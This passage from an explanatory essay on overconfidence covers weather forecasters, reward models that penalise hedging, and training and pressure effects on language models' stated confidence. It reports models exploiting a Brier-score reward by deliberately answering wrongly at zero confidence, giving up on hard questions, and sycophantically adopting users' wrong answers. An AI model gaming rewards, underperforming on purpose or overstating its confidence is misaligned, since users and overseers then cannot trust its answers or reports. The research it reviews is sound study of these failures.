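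Fear of blame could still explain the pattern if people complain only when it rains after a forecast that sounded dry. Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters changed a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that would fit the new description. The software classed anything up to 29 per cent as dry and seems to have treated all such figures as nearly equivalent, so it gave little preference to 5 per cent over 20.

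The longer forecasts are also evidence that the forecasters' fear of complaints doesn't fully explain the bias. People rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 5 points, as much as the same-day ones. Fear of complaints can't have produced the bias in these forecasts, though the designers of a computer system could build in a preference for false alarms.

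A larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 weather stations between 2008 and 2010. By then, The Weather Channel's forecasts for one to nine days ahead were on average about 1 percentage point too low, whereas they had been about 2 points too high in the earlier data. The next-day forecasts still overstated the chance of rain, but by about 2 points instead of 3. When the channel stated a 70 per cent chance, it rained 84 per cent of the time. The public presumably still disliked getting wet as much as before, so a change in methods is a more natural explanation for the shift than a change in blame.

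The National Weather Service, the US public forecaster, understated the chance of rain by 2 to 6 points on average, although people can also blame it for unexpected rain. Part of the understatement is an artefact, because the service usually displayed no figure when the chance was 10 per cent or less, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero.

### Experts who want to look well informed

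According to Bickel and colleagues, the Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50 per cent chance of rain because it believed users would take this as a sign that it didn't know. In the earlier data, its eight-day forecasts gave a 60 per cent chance 4,082 times and a 50 per cent chance only 95 times. It rained on about one day in five, so even a 50 per cent forecast would have been a strong claim, and the 60 per cent forecasts were far too strong. At nine days ahead, whatever probability the channel stated, rain followed no more than 32 per cent of the time.

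Speakers have a reason to drop honest hedges when their audience mistakes doubt for ignorance. Training can push chatbots the same way when reward models, the programs that score their answers, penalise hedging. Economists study this kind of pressure as reputational forecasting, in which experts choose their forecasts partly to seem well informed. The wish to seem well informed can move those forecasts towards the consensus or away from it.

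Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with certain symptoms have a particular illness, so a doctor's colleagues expect her next patient with those symptoms to have it. The patient's scan looks healthy to her. Half of all doctors are skilled and read 90 per cent of scans correctly, while the other half read only 50 per cent correctly. She doesn't know which kind she is, so before considering the symptoms, she gives her reading a 70 per cent chance of being right. Taking the symptoms into account, she thinks the patient is 63 per cent likely to be ill.

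Her colleagues will later learn the truth and use it to judge her skill. If they take her report at face value, a correct reading raises their estimate of the chance that she is skilled from 50 to 64 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 17 per cent.

| What she says the scan shows | Chance that this proves correct | Expected chance that colleagues give her of being skilled |
|---|---|---|
| No illness (her honest reading) | 37% | 34% |
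| Illness | 63% | 47% |

She will look more skilled if she hides her reading and agrees with everyone else. This harms the patient, because the scan should have lowered the group's confidence from 80 per cent to 63 per cent. An expert with an established reputation may feel this pressure strongly, much as the chosen advisers in the urn game had reason to be cautious to keep their client.

In the general analysis by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), forecasters gain by shading their reports towards what everyone already expected if the audience believes they are honest. But an audience that understands this stops taking the reports at face value, so a forecaster can no longer impress anyone by agreeing with expectations. Forecasts then become vaguer instead of leaning predictably in one direction.

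Experts move away from the consensus when standing out benefits them more than being right on average, as in a contest with a single prize. Bold forecasts can also make an expert look better informed when the audience judges her before it learns the outcome. A forecaster who knew only that it rains on 20 per cent of days would say "20 per cent" every day, so an expert who says "20 per cent" may seem to know nothing more. If nobody checks, she looks better informed when she says 5 or 60. The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50 per cent resembles this second case, although a forecast of 50 per cent looks uninformed without being so.

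### How to tell a hedge from a doubt

A forecaster's record can show that her stated confidence is wrong, but not why. People have argued, for example, over the reason for The Weather Channel's rain bias. To find the reason, researchers have to keep the evidence the same and change who hears the claim, whether listeners know who made it, or what the speaker gains or loses.

Researchers could show a forecaster the same weather maps under two payment rules, one that penalises missed rain and false alarms equally and another that penalises missed rain five times as heavily. A forecaster who states a 10 per cent chance of rain under the first rule and 36 per cent under the second is responding to the penalty. One who states 36 per cent under both probably believes it, because a forecaster with that belief who adjusted for the penalty would state 74 per cent under the second rule.

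A doctor may hedge out of doubt, tact or fear of blame, so a single change isn't enough to tell which is the cause. The table shows what we would expect from each cause alone.

| Change, with the same case notes | Hedge from tact | Hedge from fear of blame | Hedge from real doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient hears the opinion but never learns who gave it | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |
| Nobody will ever find out whether the doctor was right | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |
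| Only a colleague, who will check the outcome, hears the opinion | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |

Anonymity may not remove fear of blame completely, since the women in Ludwig and Thoma's experiment lowered their guesses even though nobody could identify them. It would also be best to give each version to different doctors, because one who has just told a patient "possibly" may write "40 per cent" on a confidential form to be consistent, even if she believes 70.

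Each doctor should study the evidence before learning who will hear her opinion, as in the brain-scanning experiment with four partners. She could still reconsider the evidence after she finds out.

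## Preference training and the confidence of language models

Forecasters learn from complaints which mistakes the public resents. Chatbots get similar feedback before release, because developers train them partly on people's choices between answers. If people tend to choose the answer that sounds surer, the chatbot will come to sound surer, even if its answers are no more accurate.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

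A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then usually train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes next. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

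P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. They then train the language model to write answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

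Suppose a chatbot can tell the doctor "It's pneumonia" or "I think it's pneumonia". Both wordings are right equally often, but people choose the plain one 55 per cent of the time. To reproduce those choices, the reward model needs a gap in scores of

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

If training reaches its best possible result, it multiplies the odds of the plain wording by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 times as high.

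| Question | Plain wording before training | Plain wording after training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97% |
| Medium | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 20% | 65% |

Before training, the plain wording was four times as common on easy questions as on hard ones, so it gave the doctor good evidence that a question was easy. After training, it was only one and a half times as common. No one asked for the chatbot to be overconfident, and a rater would hardly notice a 55 per cent preference in her own choices.

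### What people's choices contain

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a preference in four collections of paired answers used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0 per cent of rejected answers and 4.5 per cent of chosen answers. Phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, plain statements did better than either hedges or phrases of certainty.

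So raters weren't looking for displays of certainty, but a plain statement already sounds certain. The researchers showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer about 90 per cent of the time when it began with either a plain opening such as "The answer is" or the phrase "I'm sure it's", and about 10 per cent of the time when it began with a hedge.

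The raters may also have rejected some hedged answers because they noticed the answers were wrong, rather than because they disliked hedging. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chatbots from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53 per cent of the time and hedged answers 32 per cent. A reward model that can't check the facts could also learn to treat hedges as a sign of error, much as listeners do.

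Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model that had been trained on these collections. They used questions about capitals, with answers worded in 30 different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with phrases of certainty 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged statements means that people should prefer the plain one 99.7 per cent of the time, but the raters' actual preference was closer to the 55 per cent in the example.

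The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The collections contain long answers that differ in many ways, so a hedge has little effect on which one people choose, whereas the test answers contained almost nothing except the hedged or confident wording. Still, the comparison suggests that a reward model can turn a mild human preference into a strong one when the answers differ in little else.

### The same answer with different confidence

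*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models score the same answer when only its stated confidence changes. The answers came from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which each question has a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers added a line to each answer stating low confidence (0 to 3 out of 10) or high confidence (7 to 10). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, for rejected answers as well as chosen ones. When the rejected answer stated high confidence and the chosen answer low confidence, the models picked the rejected one much more often than they did before the lines were added.

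A rejected answer isn't always wrong, though. One that Leng and colleagues reproduce is a sensible paragraph on how to clean a car, and high confidence in an answer like that is not obviously a mistake.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by using questions with a known right answer, from four sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They tested five reward models, including the one ranked first on the current version of RewardBench. The direct version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

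The table shows how often the leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, followed two parts of that order.

| Comparison | School maths | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hedged right answer beats a direct wrong one | 27% | 46% | 67% | 43% |
| A hedged wrong answer beats a direct wrong one | 1% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

On three of the four sets, accuracy at choosing a hedged right answer over a confident wrong one was below chance. Across the five reward models, hedging the right answer reduced the share of correct choices by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The smallest reduction, 9.4 points, was in the older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. That model was close to chance even when no answer contained a hedge, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and the smaller reduction doesn't show that it was less biased against hedging.

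On PlausibleQA, however, one reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63 per cent of the time. The experiment also used only one hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", which may lower scores more than a milder "probably" would.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the reward models. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They removed that direction from every answer:

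new h = h − (p · h) p

The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell from between 9 and 31 points to less than 2 in every model, and the older model now slightly favoured hedges. Accuracy on the general test hardly changed.

Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a right answer in at least 87 per cent of cases on every set, even on questions where it failed to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 59 to 74 per cent of the time on questions it ranked correctly, and 23 to 51 per cent of the time on those it ranked incorrectly. The reward model evidently contained some information about its reliability, which the penalty on hedges had masked.

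### From the reward model to the language model

A reward model's bias matters only if training passes it on to the language model. Leng and colleagues compared two language models before and after preference training and found that their confidence ratings were mostly near the top of the scale after training, but more widely spread before it. They then trained their own models, which gave more revealing results.

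They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. If a model is overconfident at every level, its accuracy plus this error equals its average stated confidence. The table uses that sum to estimate the average stated confidence of Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Sensitivity is the area under the type 2 curve.

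| Version of the model | Right answers | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72% | 21 points | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76% | 17 points | 94% | 0.58 |
| Same reward model, but some training questions ask for confidence | 77% | 22 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Corrected reward model | 77% | 12 points | 89% | 0.56 |
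| Corrected calculation of the reward | 77% | 5 points | 82% | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse. But in their results, Llama3-8B's calibration error fell after training in nine of twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, its stated confidence rose by about one point and its accuracy by nearly five, so it became better calibrated. When their other model, Mistral-7B, answered without showing its reasoning, its error rose on five of six datasets, but by less than two points each time.

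The third row is much better evidence for the theory. In ordinary preference training, the model almost never states a number, so the reward model has no stated confidence to score. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, with the same biased reward model, Llama3-8B learned to claim near-complete certainty. Its estimated average confidence was at least 98 per cent on all six sets of questions, and its sensitivity fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, like the doctor who adds 40 points to every rating and so says 100 per cent each time. Mistral-7B moved in the same direction, but by at most three points.

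Reward models can therefore teach a language model overconfidence if it states its confidence during training. They are not the only cause, because the same table shows that Llama3-8B stated about 93 per cent confidence before any preference training, when only 72 per cent of its answers were right.

The last two rows show two repairs. In the first, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to give high confidence a better score on chosen answers and a worse one on rejected answers. In the second, they kept the reward model but hid the confidence line from it, then adjusted the score afterwards:

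new score = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and a is a running average of recent scores. Suppose a is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 gets an adjusted score of 1.9 if the model stated 90 per cent confidence and 1.3 if it stated 30 per cent. An answer that scores 0.5 gets an adjusted score of 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.7 at 30 per cent.

Both repairs reduced calibration error, but neither is a proper scoring rule. The adjusted score is linear in the stated confidence, s, so a model does best by stating 100 per cent if it expects its answer to beat the average and zero otherwise, even when its actual confidence is 70 per cent. The repairs mostly lowered average stated confidence and did little for sensitivity, which stayed slightly below its level before preference training.

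### Grading only for correctness

Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems, which a program marks right or wrong without human judgement. But Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, cite an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) that this grading rewards guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with even a 5 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

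Kalai and colleagues consider a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A doctor who is 70 per cent sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so she should abstain. Ordinary grading sets t at zero, and then it always pays to answer.

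A model can guess without claiming to be sure, however. Suppose it must give an answer and state a confidence c, and it scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is p whatever the value of c. Grading only correctness therefore neither rewards nor discourages overconfidence.

One alternative adds the Brier score to the reward for a right answer, which gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

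p² − (c − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, p, and its reward is higher the more often it is right. The table shows the expected rewards for a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right.

| What the model does | Correctness only | Brier score only | Correctness plus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 50% | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
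| States 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| States 90% | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| States 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. Experimenters who pay people according to their Brier score seldom face this problem, because participants usually give their answer before anyone scores their confidence in it.

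The combined reward in the last column is also an average of such quizzes over many values of t, in which each t has the weight 2(1 − t). Stating 70 per cent means agreeing to answer in every quiz with a t below 0.7 and to abstain in the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging quizzes over many values of t always gives a reward that doesn't punish honesty or effort.

The researchers tested these rewards on three small language models, most fully on Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. Models trained only for correctness were generally the most overconfident, except for one whose many badly formatted answers distorted the results. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the combined reward produced good calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model solved 75 per cent of medium problems with either reward, and it solved 31 per cent of hard problems with the combined reward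 compared with 32 per cent with the correctness-only reward.

A model rewarded on the Brier score alone exploited the loophole, and its accuracy on BigMath fell below 0.1 per cent. Another reward gave the Brier score double weight, so a deliberate error scored higher than a real attempt whenever the model's chance of answering correctly was below one half. The model trained on it learned to give up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. When some source texts were missing, its accuracy fell from 63 to 53 per cent on easy questions and from 21 to 10 per cent on hard ones.

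These experiments show that a model can be overconfident after training in which no person judged how it sounded, but not that grading for correctness creates the overconfidence. All the starting models had learned to answer questions in earlier training, and a reward that ignores c does not train them to change the level of confidence they started with. The results fit Leng and colleagues' finding that stated confidence can be far too high before preference training begins.

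### Token probabilities after training

Some researchers measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to the next piece of text, rather than from what it states. If a model gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.7, that seems to directly measure its private confidence. Leng and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training made models overconfident, and suggest it did so by sharpening their output probabilities.

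The earlier formulas show why sharpening could happen without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, both well calibrated. If grading rewards only correctness, the model does best by always answering A, which means raising A's probability to 1, even though A still has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Preference training also raises A's probability, but not all the way to 1. With a score gap of 0.2 in favour of A and a β of 0.1, it rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

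After preference training, a token's probability mainly indicates how likely the model is to say it, and only indirectly how likely it is to be right. Token probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for private confidence, and the confidence a model states could be a better guide, even if it is inflated.

Some early studies found that a suitable prompt can sometimes get a model to state reasonably calibrated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites among them the work of Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) on models fine-tuned with human feedback, but adds that later studies often found the opposite. The paper's own two models, with 3 billion parameters each, had calibration errors of 49 and 57 points on questions about little-known facts. Tan and colleagues' models were about as small but stated well-calibrated confidence after training with the combined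 reward, so calibration seems to depend heavily on whether training rewarded accurate confidence statements. Both papers focus on stated confidence and do not establish whether it is now a better guide than token probabilities, especially in much larger commercial models.

### Habits of expression and their place inside the model

Language models can be overconfident before preference training, so they may learn overconfidence from the text they are first trained to predict. The evidence differs for confidence stated in words and confidence stated as numbers.

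Zhou and colleagues compared how three versions of GPT-3 express confidence in words. The original version and the one with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the version with preference training used more phrases of certainty than hedges. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal. So models don't seem to learn from ordinary text to avoid hedges, although the GPT-3 versions may have differed in ways other than preference training.

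Llama3-8B's numerical confidence ratings already averaged 93 per cent before preference training. This may be because people rarely write a rating next to an answer unless they are fairly sure of it, so a model that copied them would give high ratings by default. That is a guess, but it would explain why preference training changed the model's ratings so little when nobody asked for them in training.

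Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce these high numbers. Their models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation that differed only in having the right answer in its place. They measured the model's leaning towards high confidence as

L = average raw score of six high numbers − average raw score of six low numbers

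where the raw scores are the values that the model converts into token probabilities. When they swapped the answer, the change in L closely followed the change in stated confidence, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 in the two models.

Zhao and colleagues then traced which internal connections produced the difference. About 3,000 connections out of more than 500,000 accounted for most of it, and cutting them removed 74 to 79 per cent of L. Within each model, largely the same components mattered for different sets of questions. Further tests suggested that these components respond to the answer the model has given, mostly regardless of whether it is correct. They conclude that a small part of the model produces high confidence by default, and that this part is partly separate from the parts that retrieve facts.

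This conclusion is less general because they traced the connections using only cases in which the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. In those cases, the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. The components may therefore partly reflect a preference for familiar answers, or for answers the model itself would have given.

But changing the ten most important components also improved calibration on full sets of questions. In the Llama model, subtracting a fixed amount of the "overconfident" pattern reduced the calibration error on little-known facts from 57 points to 6, and the Brier score from 0.50 to 0.15. Overwriting the pattern completely reduced the calibration error further, to 2 points, but the Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.16. Since the Brier score also depends on sensitivity, overwriting the pattern probably removed some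 useful information along with the bias.

These findings don't show where the components came from. Zhao and colleagues studied models that had already gone through instruction training, and they suggest comparing versions of a model from before and after each training stage. If the same components already produce high confidence numbers before preference training, human raters can't have caused them to form.

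### How far the human comparison goes

Language models and human advisers are most alike in how their listeners respond to confidence. People who can't check a claim tend to reward the speaker who sounds sure. Preference training builds a milder form of that reaction into a program that scores huge numbers of answers, and the program tends to give hedged answers lower scores.

Listeners behave differently when they find out whether the answers were right. Zhou and colleagues had other participants play 50 rounds of a trivia game that revealed after each round whether the chatbot had been correct. For one group, five of the first 20 answers were confident errors. The chatbot's wording was reliable again in the later rounds, but these participants made the right decision only 86 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent in a group that had seen five needless hedges instead. Some of them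 also no longer knew how to interpret its hedges. Raters might produce a reward model that penalizes false certainty, but only if they learn the outcomes in this way.

The comparison is much weaker for the speaker. Ignored advisers in the urn game overstated the evidence to win the client back. To claim the same of a language model, we would have to show that it holds an estimate of its own accuracy and states a higher one because of its audience. Researchers, including some cited by Zhao and colleagues, have found signals inside models that are related to whether an answer is true. But a model may not use these signals when it states its confidence.

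The experiments suggest that training gave the models an f, in the formula s = f(p, c), that is high almost everywhere and depends only weakly on p. After learning to claim near-complete certainty on every question, Llama3-8B wasn't exaggerating more to some listeners than to others. This is simpler than strategic overclaiming and closer to a habit of speech, although a reward created the habit. Whether f also changes with c, for example when a user objects to an answer, is a separate question.

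Researchers could test whether preference training changes a model's internal confidence (p) as well as how it reports that confidence (f) by using the measure that Friedemann and colleagues used with people. Before and after training, the model would choose whether to look up each answer, for a small penalty, before committing to it. If its stated confidence rises after training but it looks up the same answers, only its reporting has changed. If it also looks up fewer answers, the training has changed whatever guides its decisions, and the overconfidence will affect its actions as well as its statements.

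## Pressure on a language model within a conversation

A language model can sound too sure whoever is listening, but its confidence may also change when someone argues with it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) set ten models against each other in 60 three-round debates about policy. After each round, both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

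Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning average 50 per cent. The models' ratings of their own chances started well above this and rose as the debate went on. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, in some cases after telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent.

| Debate | Average rating after the first round | Average rating after the last round |
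|---|---|---|
| Main debates | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

### Why both debaters can't be right

In 37 of the 60 main debates, both models gave themselves at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. The two chances must add up to 100 per cent, so the models' ratings were at least 50 points too high in total, whichever model was the better debater.

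Two card players can each have good reason to state a 75 per cent chance of winning the same game, because neither sees the other's hand. Over many games, though, calibrated players' estimates must average 50 per cent. The debaters could read each other's speeches, so they had less reason than card players to both be confident. A model that says 83 per cent every time and wins half of its debates gets an average Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 per cent.

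Every round of these debates added new arguments, so the evidence changed. But an argument that raises one side's chances of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. New arguments could therefore justify a higher rating for one model and a lower one for its opponent, but not a rise in the average.

This rise differs from confidence matching, in which the gap between partners shrinks. Suppose two models start at 60 and 86 per cent. Their average rises by ten points whether they end at 80 and 86 or at 70 and 96, but the gap shrinks only in the first case. To test for matching, researchers would have to compare the gaps between real opponents with the gaps between models paired at random, as they have done with people. The rise looks more like the escalation in human pairs who talked, although those pairs were working together.

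Private ratings are also weaker evidence of confidence in models than in people. A person who reports to a computer has no listener to impress, but a model still gives its private rating in response to a prompt, with its own speeches in its context. Human debaters also came to favour the side they had drawn. The models that started at 50 per cent had apparently accepted the figure they were given, then moved away from it after arguing one side. Prasad and Nguyen also found that the models' private reasoning sometimes didn't match their ratings, another reason not to treat a private rating as the model's private confidence.

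An assigned role can change stated confidence even when the model has no opponent. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), researchers asked models to answer as different kinds of people, such as an expert or a layperson. The models' stated confidence followed the stereotype of each role, while their accuracy stayed the same. In the formula s = f(p, c), this looks like a change in f.

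### A first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models advice that contained no argument. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it the answer of a fictitious language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. In some conditions, the prompt left out the answer, so Gemma got no advice.

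The second prompt either included Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the answer was replaced, Gemma had to decide again without access to it. Researchers couldn't do this with human participants, because they would remember their answers.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, after dividing the model's raw scores by 3.3. This was the value that made Gemma's confidence in its first answers agree best with its accuracy, and it turns a raw probability of 98 per cent into about 77. They then compared Gemma's final confidence with that of an ideal observer. If the first confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, then

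ideal confidence in the first answer = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

If Gemma is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, Gemma's confidence should fall to 63 per cent. An adviser who is right half the time should have no effect.

The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer and how far its final confidence in the first answer was above or below the ideal. The 12 per cent in the first row is worked out from the published averages.

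| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | About 12% | 0 points |
| None | Shown | 0% | +21 points |
| Agrees | Hidden | Almost 0% | +5 points |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | +9 points |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85% | −30 points |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39% | +9 points |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma much more confident, although the answer gave it no new information. In a task that required picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer about three-quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. Seeing its own answer also made Gemma less likely to switch, but this effect disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model.

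*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six other models, which were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Its remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely that answer is to be right. The drop in confidence depends only on who seems to have given the answer, because the answer and the evidence are unchanged.

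### Did criticism lower its confidence?

An ideal observer changes its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma changed its answer far too readily when it could not see the one it had first given.

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
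| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the closest to pure social pressure, because the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance. Gemma still followed the advice in most cases where its own confidence was below 77 per cent. The second prompt's invitation to reconsider can't fully explain this, since Gemma seldom switched when the same prompt contained no advice.

However, Gemma had no access to its first answer in these conditions, so it had no way to tell that the adviser disagreed with it. It was answering the question again with a hint added. Its response shows that it gave the hint too much weight, but it wasn't a response to criticism.

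When Gemma could see both its own answer and the disagreement, as in an ordinary conversation, it ended up slightly too confident. Kumaran and colleagues argue that two biases explain this. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence, and after they subtracted that boost, disagreement lowered its confidence about twice as much as it should have. On average, the boost was larger than the excess drop. But the average covers advisers with accuracies from 50 to 100 per cent, so it could hide an excessive loss of confidence with the less accurate ones.

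Kumaran and colleagues also found that, with the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.1 times. Part of this difference could arise because confidence can't rise above 100 per cent. If a model starts at 80 per cent, the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, and the model counts all advice twice, its confidence will fall 2.2 times as far as it should after opposing advice but rise only 1.5 times as far as it should after supporting advice. Since the observed figure for supporting advice was lower than 1.5, this limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

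It is also unclear whether Gemma's private confidence fell, since token probabilities mainly reflect what a model is likely to say. Gemma might have become less sure that the first answer was correct, or it might tend to repeat any answer it has just been shown. In this experiment, change of confidence and change of answer are almost the same measurement. Asking Gemma to state its confidence as a number as well would have allowed the two to be compared.

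### Objections, authority and majorities

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives way to a user, and conformity when it gives way to a group. Most research on pressure records only the model's answers. It therefore misses cases where a model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it, and it doesn't show whether a model that switches is sure of its new answer.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, compared five kinds of pressure on five models that reason about images. They used only questions that a model had first answered correctly. A user then put forward a wrong answer, either in the same prompt as the question or after the model had answered. The table shows how often, on average, the five models adopted the wrong answer.

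| What the user does | With the question | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer | 58% | 52% |
| Claims authority | 45% | 35% |
| Says that others agree | 40% | 41% |
| Says they believe it | 30% | 33% |
| Says they are convinced | 24% | 24% |

A user who claimed to be convinced had less influence than one who just stated the answer. Reward models also score plain statements above phrases such as "I'm sure", perhaps because such phrases make a claim read as an opinion rather than a fact. Islam and colleagues found that the order of the weaker kinds of pressure depended partly on the exact wording, but a plain statement remained the strongest.

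Having already answered didn't reliably make the models more resistant to pressure. The average rate fell from 37 to 11 per cent for Grok-4.2-Reasoning but rose from 40 to 51 per cent for Claude-Sonnet-4.6. Gemma, by contrast, strongly tended to keep its first answer, although a user who asks a model to reconsider also applies more pressure than a prompt that reports another model's choice.

In Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), *SWAY*, by contrast, models usually gave way more to users who sounded surer. The researchers kept each question the same and changed only the user's remark, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", and from one side to the other. Their score is

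S = log₁₀(share choosing an answer when the user favours it / share choosing it when the user opposes it)

A score of 0 means the user's view made no difference. When models judged who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (a ratio of about 3.3) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (about 1.3). On contested yes/no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction, and moved furthest when the user sounded certain. These questions were mostly matters of opinion, where a user's certainty might reasonably count for more than when the answer is visible in an image.

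SWAY comes close to testing whether a model follows its partner's confidence when the evidence stays the same. But the models had to reply with a single word, so we know only that their answers changed.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, compared pressure from a single authoritative user with pressure from a majority of three other agents. Across 15 models, those that gave way more often to the user also tended to give way more often to the majority. In a closer study of three models, a model was less likely to give way when its initial confidence, measured by token probabilities, was higher, but high confidence did not fully prevent it.

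They explain giving way by comparing two quantities. S (not the SWAY score) is how much the social pressure adds to the wrong answer's raw score, and I is how far the right answer was ahead without pressure. A model gives way when S is greater than I. Suppose the right answer has a raw score of 5 and the wrong one 3, so I is 2. If a claim of authority raises the wrong answer's score to 6, S is 3 and the wrong answer is now ahead. The rule follows from the definitions as long as the pressure doesn't change the right answer's score. It therefore describes when the model switches, but we can't use it to determine whether the user's authority worked as evidence or as a demand for agreement.

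### When giving way is reasonable

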